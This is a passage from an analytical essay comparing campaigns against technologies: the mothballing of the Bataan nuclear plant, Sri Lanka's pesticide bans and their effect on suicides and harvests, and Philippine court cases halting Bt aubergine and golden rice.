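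Opposing the plant was dangerous. Ernesto Nazareno, a plant worker whom the movement counts among its martyrs, disappeared in 1978. In January 1981, the month construction resumed, activists founded the Nuclear-Free Philippines Coalition, which had 129 member organisations and was chaired by Lorenzo Tañada, a former senator. Activist priests led demonstrations in the towns near the plant, and nationalist and left-wing groups joined in. Communist guerrillas ran their own campaign, and in 1985 they blew up 26 of the pylons meant to carry the plant's electricity.

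The largest protest was the people's strike of 18 to 20 June 1985. Transport in Bataan stopped, many businesses closed, and supporters came from Manila and the neighbouring provinces. National Power had applied for an operating licence a year earlier, but in February 1985 the regulator's staff reported that several safety issues had to be settled before anyone loaded fuel. Veterans say that the strike came in the "nick of time" to stop National Power from loading the uranium. That may overstate its effect, since loading already depended on settling the safety issues, though the strike could have made officials less willing to settle them.

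Westinghouse declared the plant ready in January 1985, but Marcos fell 13 months later without having fuelled it. This made the next government's decision much easier. If the reactor had already run, it would have been radioactive, and Aquino would have had to switch off part of Manila's electricity supply to close it. Without the earlier halt, and with construction going at the same pace, the plant would have been ready in about mid-1983, and Marcos would have had two and a half years to start it. If protest made him call the inquiry, then delay was probably the movement's biggest achievement before 1986, though nobody could have known at the time that it would be long enough.

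### The pledge, the uprising and Chernobyl

Marcos called a presidential election for 7 February 1986. His opponent, Corazon Aquino, promised during the campaign not to operate the plant. The official count gave Marcos the victory amid widespread reports of fraud, but an army mutiny and huge crowds in Manila forced him out later that month. The campaign against the plant therefore succeeded only partly through the election, which led Aquino to make a public promise before the uprising put her in power.

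Aquino's cabinet mothballed the Bataan plant on 30 April, four days after the reactor at Chernobyl exploded and two days after the Soviet Union acknowledged the accident. But the pledge was already at least 11 weeks old when the reactor exploded, so Chernobyl can't have been the reason for it.

The Chernobyl accident made the promise very hard to break. Rene Saguisag, the minister responsible for the plant, told reporters that if the government started it up so soon after the accident, "we would be lynched". Jaime Ongpin, the finance minister, said that Chernobyl had led the government to reaffirm its decision. Ongpin had good reason to want income from the plant, given what it was costing, and without the accident he might have argued for repairing and starting it. The evidence is thin, but Chernobyl seems to have done more to prolong the refusal than to cause it. The accident wasn't enough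 by itself to stop reactors of this kind. Carlo Arcilla, then head of the state's nuclear research institute, pointed out in 2020 that plants with the same design were still running in South Korea, Slovenia and Brazil.

The movement's contribution is harder to isolate. Aquino could have attacked the contract as corrupt without help from anti-nuclear activists. But a government that thinks it was overcharged for a power station would normally sue the builder and run the station. Promising never to run it only makes sense if many voters also think it is dangerous, and the movement had spent ten years persuading them of that. This is an inference from her promise, because no poll from the time is available to test it.

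Virata thought the decision was political and had nothing to do with safety or financing. He had served Marcos and helped finance the plant, so he was hardly neutral, but the government's behaviour partly supports him. It never calculated what repairs would cost, and told Fortune that it wasn't interested in the figure because it would not operate the reactor anyway.

The expert evidence didn't point clearly to abandoning the plant, either. An IAEA team found major weaknesses in quality control in June 1984. A second IAEA team, eight months later, saw "no technical obstacle" to loading the fuel, though most of its members were not construction specialists and it spent only a week there. William Albert, an American inspector who had worked at the site for three and a half years, described welders who unplugged the ovens that kept their welding rods dry, and one who had been on shift for 26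 hours. Albert thought that repairs might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but that Aquino should pay for them and run the plant.

But the safety objections were real and much older than her candidacy. It would be fairer to say that politics settled a question on which the engineers were divided.

Sources date Aquino's mothballing of the plant to either April or November 1986 because it happened in two steps. On 30 April, the cabinet decided not to operate the plant. In June, the Los Angeles Times reported that ministers agreed on this but that Aquino had still not acted on suggestions to mothball it permanently. The formal order, Executive Order 55, followed on 4 November. It transferred the plant to the national government and made National Power its caretaker until "final disposal and/or utilization", which left open the possibility of using the plant later.

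Aquino could do all this without a new law, a court ruling or anybody's cooperation. The governor of Rio Grande do Sul, who also won office wanting to keep a technology out, needed thousands of farmers to give up a crop they were already growing. At Bataan, the roughly 700 staff had the most to lose directly. One of their supervisors later recalled that they felt too young to retire and too old to find new work.

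### Who was left with the debt

Much of the money for the plant came from the US Export-Import Bank, a government agency that helps foreign customers buy American goods. This financing, called export credit, can be a loan to the buyer for the purchase price or a promise to repay private banks if the buyer doesn't. In both cases the manufacturer is paid as it builds, and the buyer owes the lenders. In 1976 the bank authorised $277.2 million in loans and $367.2 million in guarantees, according to Multinational Monitor. By 1986 it had advanced $550 million and was the plant's largest creditor, ahead of a syndicate led by Citicorp and of Swiss and Japanese banks.

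Under this arrangement, refusing the reactor did not reduce the debt. When Aquino took over, the government still owed $1.2 billion, with interest of about $350,000 a day. Saguisag suggested "selective repudiation", with the nuclear loans as the first candidate, since in the government's view Westinghouse had supplied damaged goods. Virata replied that "the creditor is very different from the maker himself". A bank that had lent in good faith would expect repayment even if the plant was defective. Ongpin and the central bank's president agreed with him on this, because they were trying to renegotiate the rest of the country's foreign debt and could not risk frightening lenders. Aquino decided to pay, and her successors kept paying until 2007.

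She tried to recover the money from Westinghouse instead. The Philippines sued in New Jersey, alleging that Westinghouse and Burns and Roe had funnelled $26 million to Marcos and Disini. The judge sent most of the claims to arbitration, and in May 1993 a jury cleared both companies on the rest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philippines Loses Bribery Suit Against Westinghouse*. After hearing 40 witnesses, the jurors found too little evidence that Disini had passed any money to Marcos. The verdict doesn't contradict the later Philippine judgment, which concerned Disini's own commissions.

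The suit was also unlikely to pay off financially. The Christian Science Monitor's *Philippines Takes on US Corporate Giant* reports that the judge had limited possible damages to $26 million, the amount of the alleged bribe. The government's American lawyers reportedly received more than $35 million, and the government turned down two settlement offers worth up to $100 million in cash and credits. A former justice secretary said the case was about Westinghouse's immoral conduct towards the Filipino people, which may be why the government gave so little weight to the money.

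Maintaining the mothballed plant has been cheap by comparison, at roughly $1 million a year, as officials predicted in 1986. VERA Files puts National Power's annual spending at 40 to 50 million pesos, and a Senate hearing put the 2020 budget at 52 million pesos, at about 50 pesos to the dollar. Nuclear Engineering International gives an estimated $40–50 million a year, apparently a currency error.

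### Did the idle plant cause the blackouts?

The island of Luzon, which includes Manila, ran short of electricity from about 1989 to 1993. By July 1993, Manila had no power for eight to ten hours a day. Factories stopped, and hospitals ran their intensive care units on generators. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the plant's 620 megawatts would have been enough to meet demand.

The refusal alone doesn't explain the blackouts, because Aquino's government had plenty of warning and never replaced the missing capacity. In 1986 officials already expected a shortage by 1990, and National Power estimated that a coal-fired plant of the same size would cost $600 million and take three years to start generating. If the government had ordered one that summer, it could have been running in 1989 or 1990. A congressional committee warned again in 1988 of a crisis if nobody found an alternative.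 Aquino had broken up Marcos's energy programme, and the energy minister, whom many considered competent, had left the country.

The nuclear plant might not have prevented the shortage either. It needed repairs of unknown length, and a single large unit can fail. If it had worked, it would probably have shortened the blackouts. Most of the blame probably belongs to the government's failure to build a substitute. The government had the time to build one but perhaps not the money, because it was already paying for a power station that produced nothing. An assessment of the refusal should still count at least some of the afternoon blackouts in Manila among its harms.

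The blackouts were also the hardest test of whether the decision would last. Fidel Ramos, who was elected president in 1992, did not object to nuclear power, and he appointed task forces to study repairing the plant or converting it to another fuel. But he upheld Aquino's decision in 1993, despite the power shortage and the finished reactor.

### Nuclear power returns to the agenda

The refusal has lasted through six changes of president, but it covered only one plant. Anti-nuclear activists helped to get a ban on nuclear weapons into the 1987 constitution, but not a ban on nuclear power. Every few years somebody has proposed reviving Bataan, and in 2017 South Korean and Russian firms offered to refurbish it for $1 billion and $2–3 billion respectively. Accidents elsewhere have helped the opponents more than once. For example, a congressman's push to recommission the plant was set back by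 the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

In 2022 Filipinos elected Ferdinand Marcos Jr, the dictator's son. In September 2025 the country adopted a nuclear safety law, Republic Act 12305, which creates an independent regulator called PhilATOM. The previous regulator also had the job of promoting nuclear technology. In 2026 war in the Middle East disrupted oil and gas shipments, and Marcos declared a national energy emergency. On 27 July he told Congress, "Perhaps it is time for us to revisit nuclear energy production" (The Straits Times, *Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr says ‘perhaps time to revisit nuclear energy’*, 2026).

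His argument is mainly about electricity prices, which are among the highest in South-East Asia. His own energy department is more careful, and one of its directors told a conference in Manila that nobody was promising that nuclear power would "magically bring down electricity prices" (World Nuclear News, *Philippines advances plans for nuclear power as energy demand rises*, 2026). The government aims for 1.2 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2032, about twice what Bataan would have supplied, and 4.8 gigawatts by 2050.

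Morong acted first, when its council passed an ordinance on 22 June 2026 that prohibits nuclear power plants and the storage of radioactive material in the municipality (Esconde, 2026, *Town hosting closed nuke plant passes no-nuke zone ordinance*). The campaigners noted that this was the anniversary of the 1985 strike. Courts may strike the ordinance down, because the Supreme Court has consistently ruled that local rules cannot contradict national law. But it would give opponents of nuclear power grounds for a lawsuit, and Philippine courts have stopped GM crops that the national government had approved.

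The new safety law could be a bigger obstacle to the old plant because, according to Nuclear Engineering International, it forbids nuclear sites in areas classed as high-risk for natural hazards. PhilATOM may have to answer the question Ibe raised about Mount Natib in 1978, but it would have more independence from the president than he had.

Reviving Bataan and building reactors elsewhere have become separate issues, which weakens the old campaign's position. Its arguments about a volcano, a 1976 design and a corrupt contract don't apply to a new reactor in another province. Senator Erwin Tulfo wants the government to give up on Bataan for safety reasons and build a new plant instead (Lelis, 2026, *'Philippines should not revive Bataan nuclear plant'*). The energy department has identified seven possible sites in five provinces, including Bataan. In Pangasinan, another of the five, an environmental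 coalition has asked the town of Labrador to block a proposed 1,000-megawatt plant by declaring itself nuclear-free (Quitasol, 2026, *Environmental Coalition Pushes for Nuclear-Free Zone in Pangasinan*).

Foreign finance is again part of the dispute. In November 2026, Bataan's anti-nuclear groups began campaigning against the possible sale of the plant. They object to a proposed $5 billion American financing facility for nuclear projects and want the government to publish a South Korean study that reportedly found the old plant fit to operate, according to Monte De Ramos (2026) in *Coalition slams proposed BNNP sale, demands nuke-free energy roadmap*.

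The government aims to hold its first nuclear tender in June 2027, possibly with state funding for the winner (Lelis, 2026, *Government eyes first nuclear auction in mid-2027*), and to award a project by the end of that year (Cepeda, 2026, *Philippines renews nuclear push, 40 years after mothballing Bataan plant*). Filipinos elect their next president in May 2028, and Marcos can't stand again. If the timetable slips by even six months, the decision could again depend on what a candidate has promised.

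## Proving harm and offering a substitute: pesticide bans in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka banned its deadliest pesticides without waiting for an election. In the mid-1990s it had one of the highest suicide rates in the world. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) puts the rate at 47 deaths a year per 100,000 people, about 80% of them from pesticides. Doctors found out which products were killing people, and officials in the agriculture department took them off the market between 1995 and 2011. Farmers had little say and hardly protested. In 2021 the government stopped imports of all synthetic pesticides and fertilisers at nine days' notice, and dropped the policy that November.

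### A regulator that could act alone

Sri Lanka imports all its pesticides, so officials can stop a product at the port. The Control of Pesticides Act of 1980, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) helped to draft, gave specialists the power to do this. A registrar of pesticides, who must be a highly qualified agricultural scientist, runs the system with a 15-member technical committee that includes the heads of the government's agriculture and health services.

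Pearson, Zwi and colleagues interviewed 14 people for *Policymaking ‘under the radar’* (2013) to find out how this office came to deal with suicide. Hospital doctors had been publishing papers on pesticide poisoning since the early 1980s. Some worked at the University of Peradeniya, where most of the pesticide officials and industry representatives had studied agriculture. From 1988 a national poisons centre gave the doctors a regular link to the registrar. But the agriculture department still saw suicide as a social problem outside its remit.

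The World Health Organization (WHO) changed that in 1995 by publishing figures that embarrassed the government. In 1997 the president appointed a committee, which met monthly for a year and wrote a national strategy with six aims, four of which concerned pesticides. Politicians then mostly lost interest, but officials now had a mandate to treat suicide as a reason for banning a pesticide. The country had no pesticide manufacturers to lobby against them, and the civil war kept politicians busy.

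Pearson and colleagues took part in some of the events they describe, and their team included the registrar, so their account may be too favorable to the officials. But it does include an uncomfortable admission from a government official, who called farmers "a very passive stakeholder" and felt sorry that nobody represented them.

### Finding the products behind most deaths

The police keep national suicide statistics, which show how many people died from pesticides but not which pesticides, so the registrar needed hospital records to identify the products.

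The first big step relied on a simpler test, the WHO's hazard classes. In 1995 Sri Lanka finished removing the insecticides in the most hazardous class, including monocrotophos and methamidophos. In 1988–90 these had made up 60–75% of the country's imports of organophosphates, then a leading group of insecticides. Farmers switched to endosulfan, which the WHO ranked as less hazardous, but hospital reports soon showed that it was causing many deaths too. Sri Lanka banned endosulfan in 1998 according to *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning* (Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues, 2008), or in 1997 according to Pearson and colleagues.

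Within a few years, hospitals in the North Central Province were admitting no one poisoned by any of the three pesticides. They still admitted as many people for pesticide poisoning as before, but fewer of them died. Much self-harm in Sri Lanka is impulsive, so having a less toxic product in the house can save a life.

From 2002, researchers recorded the product taken and the outcome for every poisoning patient at a group of rural hospitals. Three products (dimethoate, fenthion and paraquat) accounted for about three-quarters of the pesticide deaths. In 2008 the technical committee decided to withdraw them. The government cut the import quotas by a third each year, starting in 2008 for dimethoate and fenthion and in 2009 for paraquat, according to *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024).

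Officials had other options that would have upset the industry less. Pearson, Anthony and Buckley (2010), in *Prospective policy analysis*, asked a panel of seven officials, doctors and academics to rank eight options. Bans came first, because the law already existed and nobody had to persuade farmers to change their habits. Higher taxes on the more toxic products came last, partly because they would have involved politicians and the finance ministry. Locked storage boxes for farm households, which manufacturers and international organisations favoured, came fifth. A large randomised trial later found that better storage did not reduce self-poisoning.

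### Counting the deaths that did not happen

Knipe and colleagues estimated the effect of the 2008–2011 bans from police records. They calculated the trend in suicide rates from 2001 to 2010, extended it to 2015, and compared the projection with the deaths police recorded. The overall suicide rate fell from 18.3 per 100,000 in 2011 to 14.3 in 2015. The rate of suicide by pesticide halved, from 8.5 to 4.2, while the rate for all other methods rose slightly, from 9.9 to 10.1.

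The table gives the difference between recorded and expected deaths.

| Year | Pesticide suicides | Suicides by other methods | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 203 fewer | 80 more | 129 fewer |
| 2012 | 538 fewer | 239 more | 282 fewer |
| 2013 | 802 fewer | 471 more | 290 fewer |
| 2014 | 909 fewer | 368 more | 504 fewer |
| 2015 | 937 fewer | 394 more | 495 fewer |

The columns don't add up exactly because each comes from a separate statistical model. The 95% confidence intervals are also wide, running from 574 to 1,389 for the 937 and from 191 to 828 for the 495. The paper reports the 2015 rise in deaths by other methods as 645 in its text but 394 in its table, and the 394 fits the overall figure better.

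The better measure of lives saved is 495, rather than the more often quoted 937, because it allows for people who died in other ways instead. That makes the benefit about half as large, though still considerable for a policy that cost the government very little. The estimate may be too low, because the baseline includes three years after the phase-out began. The fall was larger when Knipe and colleagues ended the baseline in 2007.

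Something else could have caused the decline. Farmers might have been using less pesticide of every kind, but FAO data show use rising again in 2013, when pesticide deaths were still falling. Unemployment fell and medical care probably improved, but both changed gradually, while pesticide deaths dropped sharply just after the bans. Suicide also declined in China over the same period, and researchers have attributed that decline to urbanisation and better education, among other causes. Knipe and colleagues had no control group without bans, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from one country's trend.

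A second round of bans provides something close to that comparison. Between 2013 and 2016, Sri Lanka restricted four much less toxic products, including glyphosate and the insecticide chlorpyrifos, for reasons unrelated to acute poisoning. Noghrehchi and colleagues studied 79,780 patients admitted to ten rural hospitals for self-poisoning between 2002 and 2019, a period that covers both rounds. Among patients who had taken pesticides, 10.9% died before the first round, compared with 3.9% from 2012 to 2019. After the second round, the share of patients who had taken pesticides did not fall further, and the death rate among them rose, averaging 4.9% in 2015–2019.

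The death rate probably depended on which pesticides were banned. Banning the most toxic ones saved lives, and banning milder ones pushed some people back towards more dangerous products. If better hospitals or a stronger economy had caused the earlier improvement, the death rate should have kept falling after 2015.

Deaths in part of Anuradhapura, a farming district, fit this explanation. Weerasinghe, Pearson and colleagues (2020), in *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka*, identified the product in 105 pesticide suicides there between 2011 and 2016. None involved dimethoate or fenthion, but 59 involved one or both of two insecticides that were still legal. Those two had caused only 7% of pesticide suicides in an earlier hospital study in the same province, and they had become the best-selling pesticides in local shops. The registrar's work was therefore not finished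 in 2011, because somebody has to keep checking the records after every ban.

A weakness of the hospital study is that several hospitals stopped recruiting patients after 2016 when funding ran short, but national hospital data show a similar pattern. *Trends of poisoning types in Sri Lanka* (Rubbo, Rajapakse and colleagues, 2025) found that the death rate among pesticide patients halved between 2008 and 2012, then rose slowly to a peak in 2018 that was still 60% below its earlier high. Admissions for pesticide poisoning kept rising until 2012, so the first gains came from more patients surviving rather than fewer people needing treatment.

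The improvement has lasted, though it has stopped growing. *Reflections on the trends of suicide in Sri Lanka, 1997–2022* (Bandara, Wickrama and colleagues, 2024) reports that the national suicide rate fell from 38 per 100,000 in 1997 to 15 in 2022. The rate among men has been rising since 2016 because of suicides by other methods, and the overall rate is well above the world average of 9. Controlling pesticides could do little about debt, drinking or domestic violence.

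### What the bans cost farmers

The pesticide industry and some agronomists had warned that bans would reduce harvests or raise prices. To check this for the bans of the 1990s, Manuweera and colleagues compared Sri Lanka's yields of cereals, pulses and root crops with those of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh from 1980 to 2005, and looked separately at rice and 13 vegetables. Yields did not drop when the bans took effect, and they varied no more from year to year than in the neighbouring countries. Rice became about two and a half times as expensive to grow between 1990 and 2003, but this was in line with the fall of the rupee, and the bans produced no visible jump in costs.

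This was partly due to planning. The agriculture department ran the bans and made sure farmers had another affordable insecticide for each crop and pest. The banned products had not been cheaper than similar ones, so switching cost little. It was partly due to luck, because rice in Sri Lanka needs less insecticide than many farmers had assumed.

Manuweera worked in the registrar's office and so was assessing its own policy. The method could also have missed small losses, as the paper acknowledges, because water, soil and seed variety affect rice yields far more. But it would have detected anything like the collapse the industry had feared. Rice yields also rose during the period Knipe and colleagues studied, which included the second set of bans.

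### Glyphosate: a ban that went around the registrar

When paraquat disappeared, farmers relied more on glyphosate to kill weeds. In 2015 Sri Lanka became the first country to ban glyphosate completely. *The politics of glyphosate regulation* (Dorlach and Gunasekara, 2023) reconstructs what happened from public documents.

Since the 1990s a kidney disease of unknown cause had been spreading among rice farmers in the North Central Province. In February 2014 Channa Jayasumana, a doctor and researcher at a university there, published a paper suggesting that glyphosate carried toxic metals into the kidneys. The paper called this a hypothesis with limited testing. Within weeks President Mahinda Rajapaksa ordered glyphosate off the market, but he suspended the order in April after businesses and the registrar's office objected. The office said that nobody had proved the theory.

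Maithripala Sirisena, who came from the affected region, then ran against Rajapaksa for president and promised to ban chemicals linked to the disease. He needed the support of a small Buddhist party whose leader, the monk Rathana Thero, was campaigning for organic farming. Sirisena won in January 2015 with 51% of the vote. In June his government banned glyphosate through a ministerial order on imports, which did not require the registrar's agreement.

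Enforcement was poor and a large black market developed. Tea growers, who used more glyphosate than anyone else, said that weeding now cost them much more. In 2016 experts at a WHO meeting in Colombo found the evidence on kidney disease inconclusive. Two events in early 2018 seem to have ended the full ban. Sirisena's party did very badly in local elections, and newspapers reported that Japan had rejected shipments of Sri Lankan tea over residues of a different weedkiller, which growers were said to be using instead. In May the cabinet let tea and rubber plantations use glyphosate again for three years. A later government lifted the rest of the ban in August 2022.

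The ban lasted three years in full and seven in part, so the glyphosate campaigners achieved something. But their evidence had convinced a politician who needed allies and had not convinced the officials whose job was to assess it. Once the politician's needs changed, the ban had few defenders inside the government.

### Nine days' notice: the import ban of 2021

Gotabaya Rajapaksa, Mahinda's brother, became president in November 2019. He told parliament the following January that farmers would move to organic fertiliser over ten years. On 27 April 2021 his government announced that it would stop importing all chemical fertilisers and pesticides from 6 May. Farmers could use whatever was already in the country.

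Rajapaksa's government justified the ban on health and environmental grounds. But Sri Lanka was also running out of foreign currency, and saving it was the actual purpose, according to slides published with VoxDev's *When an entire country loses access to fertiliser* (2026), a summary of a study of the ban. Fertiliser subsidies were also a burden on the budget. The state paid about 86% of the price of rice farmers' fertiliser in 2019, and from mid-2020 supplied it free for up to five acres, according to a 2021 policy note by PRCI, an agricultural research programme.

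The expected savings were mainly on fertiliser. *Sri Lanka's tragic organic farming experiment*, an article in the trade publication Eurofresh Distribution, says the government hoped to save $400 million a year on it. All the country's pesticide imports had cost only about $12 million in 2008. Dorlach and Gunasekara think the currency shortage was the most immediate motive, but they point out that Rathana Thero also supported Rajapaksa and that Jayasumana sat on the task force advising him on the ban. The organic farming campaigners had wanted a ban like this for years, and the currency crisis gave the government a reason to impose it at once.

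According to the slides, fertiliser imports fell by 99%, rice yields by more than 30%, and exports of crops that need a lot of fertiliser by 35%. *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2023) also found dramatic declines in farm production, using customs data from individual firms and satellite estimates of yields. Eurofresh Distribution reports an 18% drop in tea output.

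Sri Lanka normally grows nearly all its own rice. Global Press Journal reports that it imported 147,091 tonnes in 2021, up from 15,770 in 2020, and that more than 90% of the 2021 imports arrived in November and December. In the northern district of Vavuniya, the rice harvest fell by about half. Eurofresh Distribution puts the cost of importing rice at $450 million, more than the country had hoped to save on fertiliser. That figure must include purchases after 2021, because spread over the 2021 imports alone it would come to about $3,000 a tonne, many times the normal price of rice.

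*"Ad hoc policy decisions" in the news* (Schölin, Hashini and colleagues, 2024) analysed 102 articles on the pesticide part of the ban in nine newspapers. Supportive arguments, which mostly cited health, the environment or organic farming, outnumbered critical ones. Only 11 articles quoted farmers, plantation owners or others who used the chemicals. Criticism grew over time. One newspaper reported that the price of a packet of insecticide had risen from 700 to 1,700 rupees, and others described smuggling by sea.

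The government backed down in stages. On 31 July it replaced the fertiliser ban with a licensing requirement, but PRCI noted soon afterwards that the government had not issued any licences. It revoked the ban in November. Sri Lanka defaulted on its foreign debt the following May, and protesters forced Rajapaksa out of office in July 2022. The ban was only one cause of these events, since tax cuts in 2019 and the loss of tourism during the pandemic had already badly damaged the public finances.

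There is no sign that the broader ban prevented more suicides either. Rajapakse, Silva and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic and Lockdowns on Self-Poisoning and Suicide*, found that the number of suicides nationwide stayed roughly constant from 2016 to 2021. This is weak evidence that the ban had no effect, because the ban was short and farmers still had old stocks.

### Which differences mattered

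| | Targeted bans, 1995–2011 | Glyphosate, 2015 | All farm chemicals, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A few products at a time | One product | Every synthetic fertiliser and pesticide |
| Evidence of harm | WHO hazard class, then hospital records | A disputed hypothesis | General claims about health and the environment |
| Substitute | Other products for each crop | Nothing as cheap for tea | Far too little organic fertiliser |
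| Notice | Three years for the last three products | About a month | Nine days |
| Who decided | Registrar and technical committee | President and cabinet | President and cabinet |
| Result | Deaths fell and harvests held up | Exemptions after three years | Revoked within seven months |

The 2021 ban and the glyphosate ban both failed, and in both cases farmers lacked an affordable substitute. Breadth alone doesn't explain the 2021 failure, since the glyphosate ban covered only one product and also failed. Short notice isn't a full explanation either, since tea growers had three years to adapt to losing glyphosate and were still demanding it back. Breadth did make the lack of substitutes worse in 2021, because farmers who lost every insecticide couldn't switch to another one. More notice would have helped only if somebody had used the time to produce enough organic fertiliser.

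The comparison between the insecticide bans and 2021 is not entirely fair, because most of the damage in 2021 probably came from the lack of fertiliser. Every crop needs nutrients, whereas insecticide only helps when pests come. The government stopped imports of both on the same day, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects.

The records of harm are the reason the targeted bans saved lives, though they had little to do with whether harvests survived. The bans of 2013–2016 went through without that kind of evidence, and deaths among pesticide patients became more common.

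### When evidence moves a regulator, and when a ban will not last

The hospital evidence worked because it identified specific products. A registrar can refuse to register dimethoate, but can't do much with a general finding that pesticides kill people. The doctors also took their findings to an office with the legal power to act, and kept working with it for two decades. Even so, the agriculture department accepted that suicide was its concern only after the embarrassment of 1995. A campaign with good evidence but no response may therefore do better to persuade an agency that the problem is its responsibility than to commission another study.

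Regulators can also act on evidence more easily when refusal meets little political resistance. At Bataan, Librado Ibe had the legal authority and the expert reports too, but the president wanted the plant. In Sri Lanka, no president wanted the pesticide monocrotophos. The registrar was independent, but that independence faced no serious test until 2014, and when a president did want something, his government bypassed the office.

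Both failures had some early warning signs. The government used an import order instead of the normal pesticide procedure, so the specialists never had to find a substitute. In 2021 it also had a motive that would disappear as soon as the country needed to import rice. Black-market prices are another sign, because they show that users have found no substitute they can afford. The clearest sign is an exemption for the users with the most political influence. In 2018 the government let tea and rubber growers use glyphosate again under an exemption it called temporary. It never ended the exemption, and four years later everyone else was allowed to use glyphosate again too.

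## Going to court: GM crops in the Philippines, Kenya and India

In 2022, groups in the Philippines sued over golden rice, a GM rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. They persuaded the Court of Appeals that scientists disagreed about its safety and that officials were not monitoring it properly, and in April 2024 the court revoked the rice's permit. The groups did not have to show that golden rice had harmed anyone, whereas the Sri Lankan doctors needed years of hospital records to show which pesticides were killing people.

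Courts can therefore help a campaign that has already lost the argument with the regulator. But most of what they give is temporary.

### What a court can give a campaign

People who sue need standing, which is the right to bring a case. In many legal systems they must show that they have suffered harm themselves, which is hard when nobody has planted the crop yet. The Philippine and Kenyan constitutions make standing easier to establish by giving everyone a right to a healthy environment. In Kenya the person suing doesn't have to show that anybody has suffered loss or injury. Opponents of the Bataan reactor had no such environmental right to rely on in the American courts.

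Once a case has begun, the campaign can ask for an interim order, which keeps things as they are until the court decides. Kenya's Court of Appeal grants one if the appeal is arguable, if winning it would be pointless without the order, and if the order is in the public interest. An appeal is arguable if it raises at least one serious legal question, even if it isn't likely to succeed. A campaign with a fairly weak case can therefore stop a technology for as long as the court takes to decide.

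The burden of proof normally falls on whoever alleges harm, but the precautionary principle shifts some of it to whoever wants to introduce the technology. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippines court bungled its interpretation of the precautionary principle* (2024) quotes the best-known version, from the Rio Declaration of 1992. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, that version rules out using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The version in the Philippine rules for environmental cases is stronger. If serious and irreversible damage is scientifically plausible but uncertain, "actions shall be taken" to avoid or reduce the threat, with no mention of cost.

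Judges rarely issue a permanent ruling that a crop is unsafe. They usually find a fault in how officials approved it and order them to correct the fault. The order binds officials only until they do so, after which they can approve the same crop again.

### The aubergine trials that had already finished

Like Bt cotton, Bt aubergine makes its own insecticide, which protects it from a caterpillar that bores into the fruit. Mahyco, the company behind India's first legal GM cotton, developed the crop, and the University of the Philippines Los Baños (UPLB) bred the trait into local varieties. UPLB received permits for field trials in 2010.

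In April 2012 Greenpeace and Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, asked the Philippine Supreme Court for a writ of *kalikasan* ("nature"), an order protecting the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The court issued it within a week, but at that stage the writ does little more than require the other side to answer. The Supreme Court then sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear the evidence.

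In May 2013 the Philippine Court of Appeals ordered the trials to stop. The Supreme Court agreed on 8 December 2015, reasoning that poor farmers grow most of the country's aubergines and that genetic contamination could be disastrous and irreversible. The Supreme Court banned the trials permanently and struck down the government's 2002 rules on GM crops. It also froze every application to test, grow or import GM organisms until the government wrote new rules (Philippine Court of Appeals, 2024).

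On 26 July 2016 the Supreme Court set its own decision aside. UPLB had finished the trials and the permits had expired before the Court of Appeals ruled in 2013, so there had been nothing left to stop. The government had also replaced the 2002 rules, so the judges thought it pointless to rule on the old ones. They said they should never have discussed whether the aubergine was safe.

The ban had lasted less than eight months and prevented no trials. UPLB kept its data and in August 2020 used them to apply for permission to sell the aubergine as food. An interim order in 2012 might have helped the campaign more than the permanent one did in 2015.

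The campaign did win new rules, though. The 2016 rules gave the health and environment departments a role in decisions about GM crops, required officials to publish applications and permits online, and barred scientists with ties to applicants from the risk review panel. In August 2021 the same groups learned from the agriculture department's website that officials had issued permits for golden rice. Three years later the Court of Appeals faulted the government for not following the 2016 rules.

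### Why the court stopped golden rice

The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body, applied to test golden rice in February 2017. Masipag and Greenpeace objected that April and asked for a hearing, which they say they never got. Officials approved field trials in May 2019, use as food that December, and commercial growing in July 2021. The Philippines was the first country to approve commercial growing.

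The groups complained to the agriculture secretary, who rejected the complaint in June 2022. PhilRice later argued that they should have appealed against that rejection before going to court, but the judges thought it unreasonable to make them exhaust every administrative step when the public interest was so strong. In October 2022 the groups went to the Supreme Court. It issued a writ of kalikasan on 18 April 2023 and again sent the case to the Court of Appeals, which ruled on 17 April 2024. The ruling also covered the aubergine.

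Bautista's *CA stops GMO production* reports that the court heard expert witnesses from all sides and found "no consensus" on whether the two crops were safe. The court held that three conditions for precaution were present: uncertainty, possible irreversible harm and possible serious harm. The burden of proof lay with those who wanted to change the status quo, which meant the government.

This part of the ruling is open to criticism. Each side in a lawsuit chooses its own experts, so they will nearly always disagree. If that disagreement is enough to show uncertainty, a campaign can create uncertainty by calling a witness. The Philippine rule also requires the damage to be scientifically plausible, and judging that was where the court most needed to weigh the evidence instead of counting opinions. In defence of the ruling, someone has to bear the risk of a mistake, and a seed that spreads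 is harder to recall than a pesticide.

The court found "no genuine, exhaustive, independent, and active monitoring" by the regulators, a finding that doesn't depend on who was right about the science. A member of the government's biosafety committee had said that new information from a consumer would prompt officials to review a permit. The court replied that officials were waiting for information that the 2016 rules required them to look for.

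The judges revoked both commercial permits. They also issued a writ of continuing mandamus, which lets a court supervise an agency until the agency has done its duty. They ordered the departments to submit better procedures for assessing risks and monitoring crops. Until they did so, nobody could get a permit for any GM organism, even to import one, according to *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* (Pulta, 2024).

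That last order would have affected far more than two crops, and the court dropped it on 15 August 2024. The Inquirer reports that the judges kept everything else, including the halt on golden rice and the aubergine. Officials have since approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, for commercial growing in April 2026.

### The case for golden rice and the case against it

Vitamin A deficiency affects more than 15% of Filipino children under six, according to PhilRice. The institute says golden rice could double the vitamin A intake of children in the poorest 40% of the population. The vitamin would reach them through food they already eat. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had found golden rice safe to eat by May 2018.

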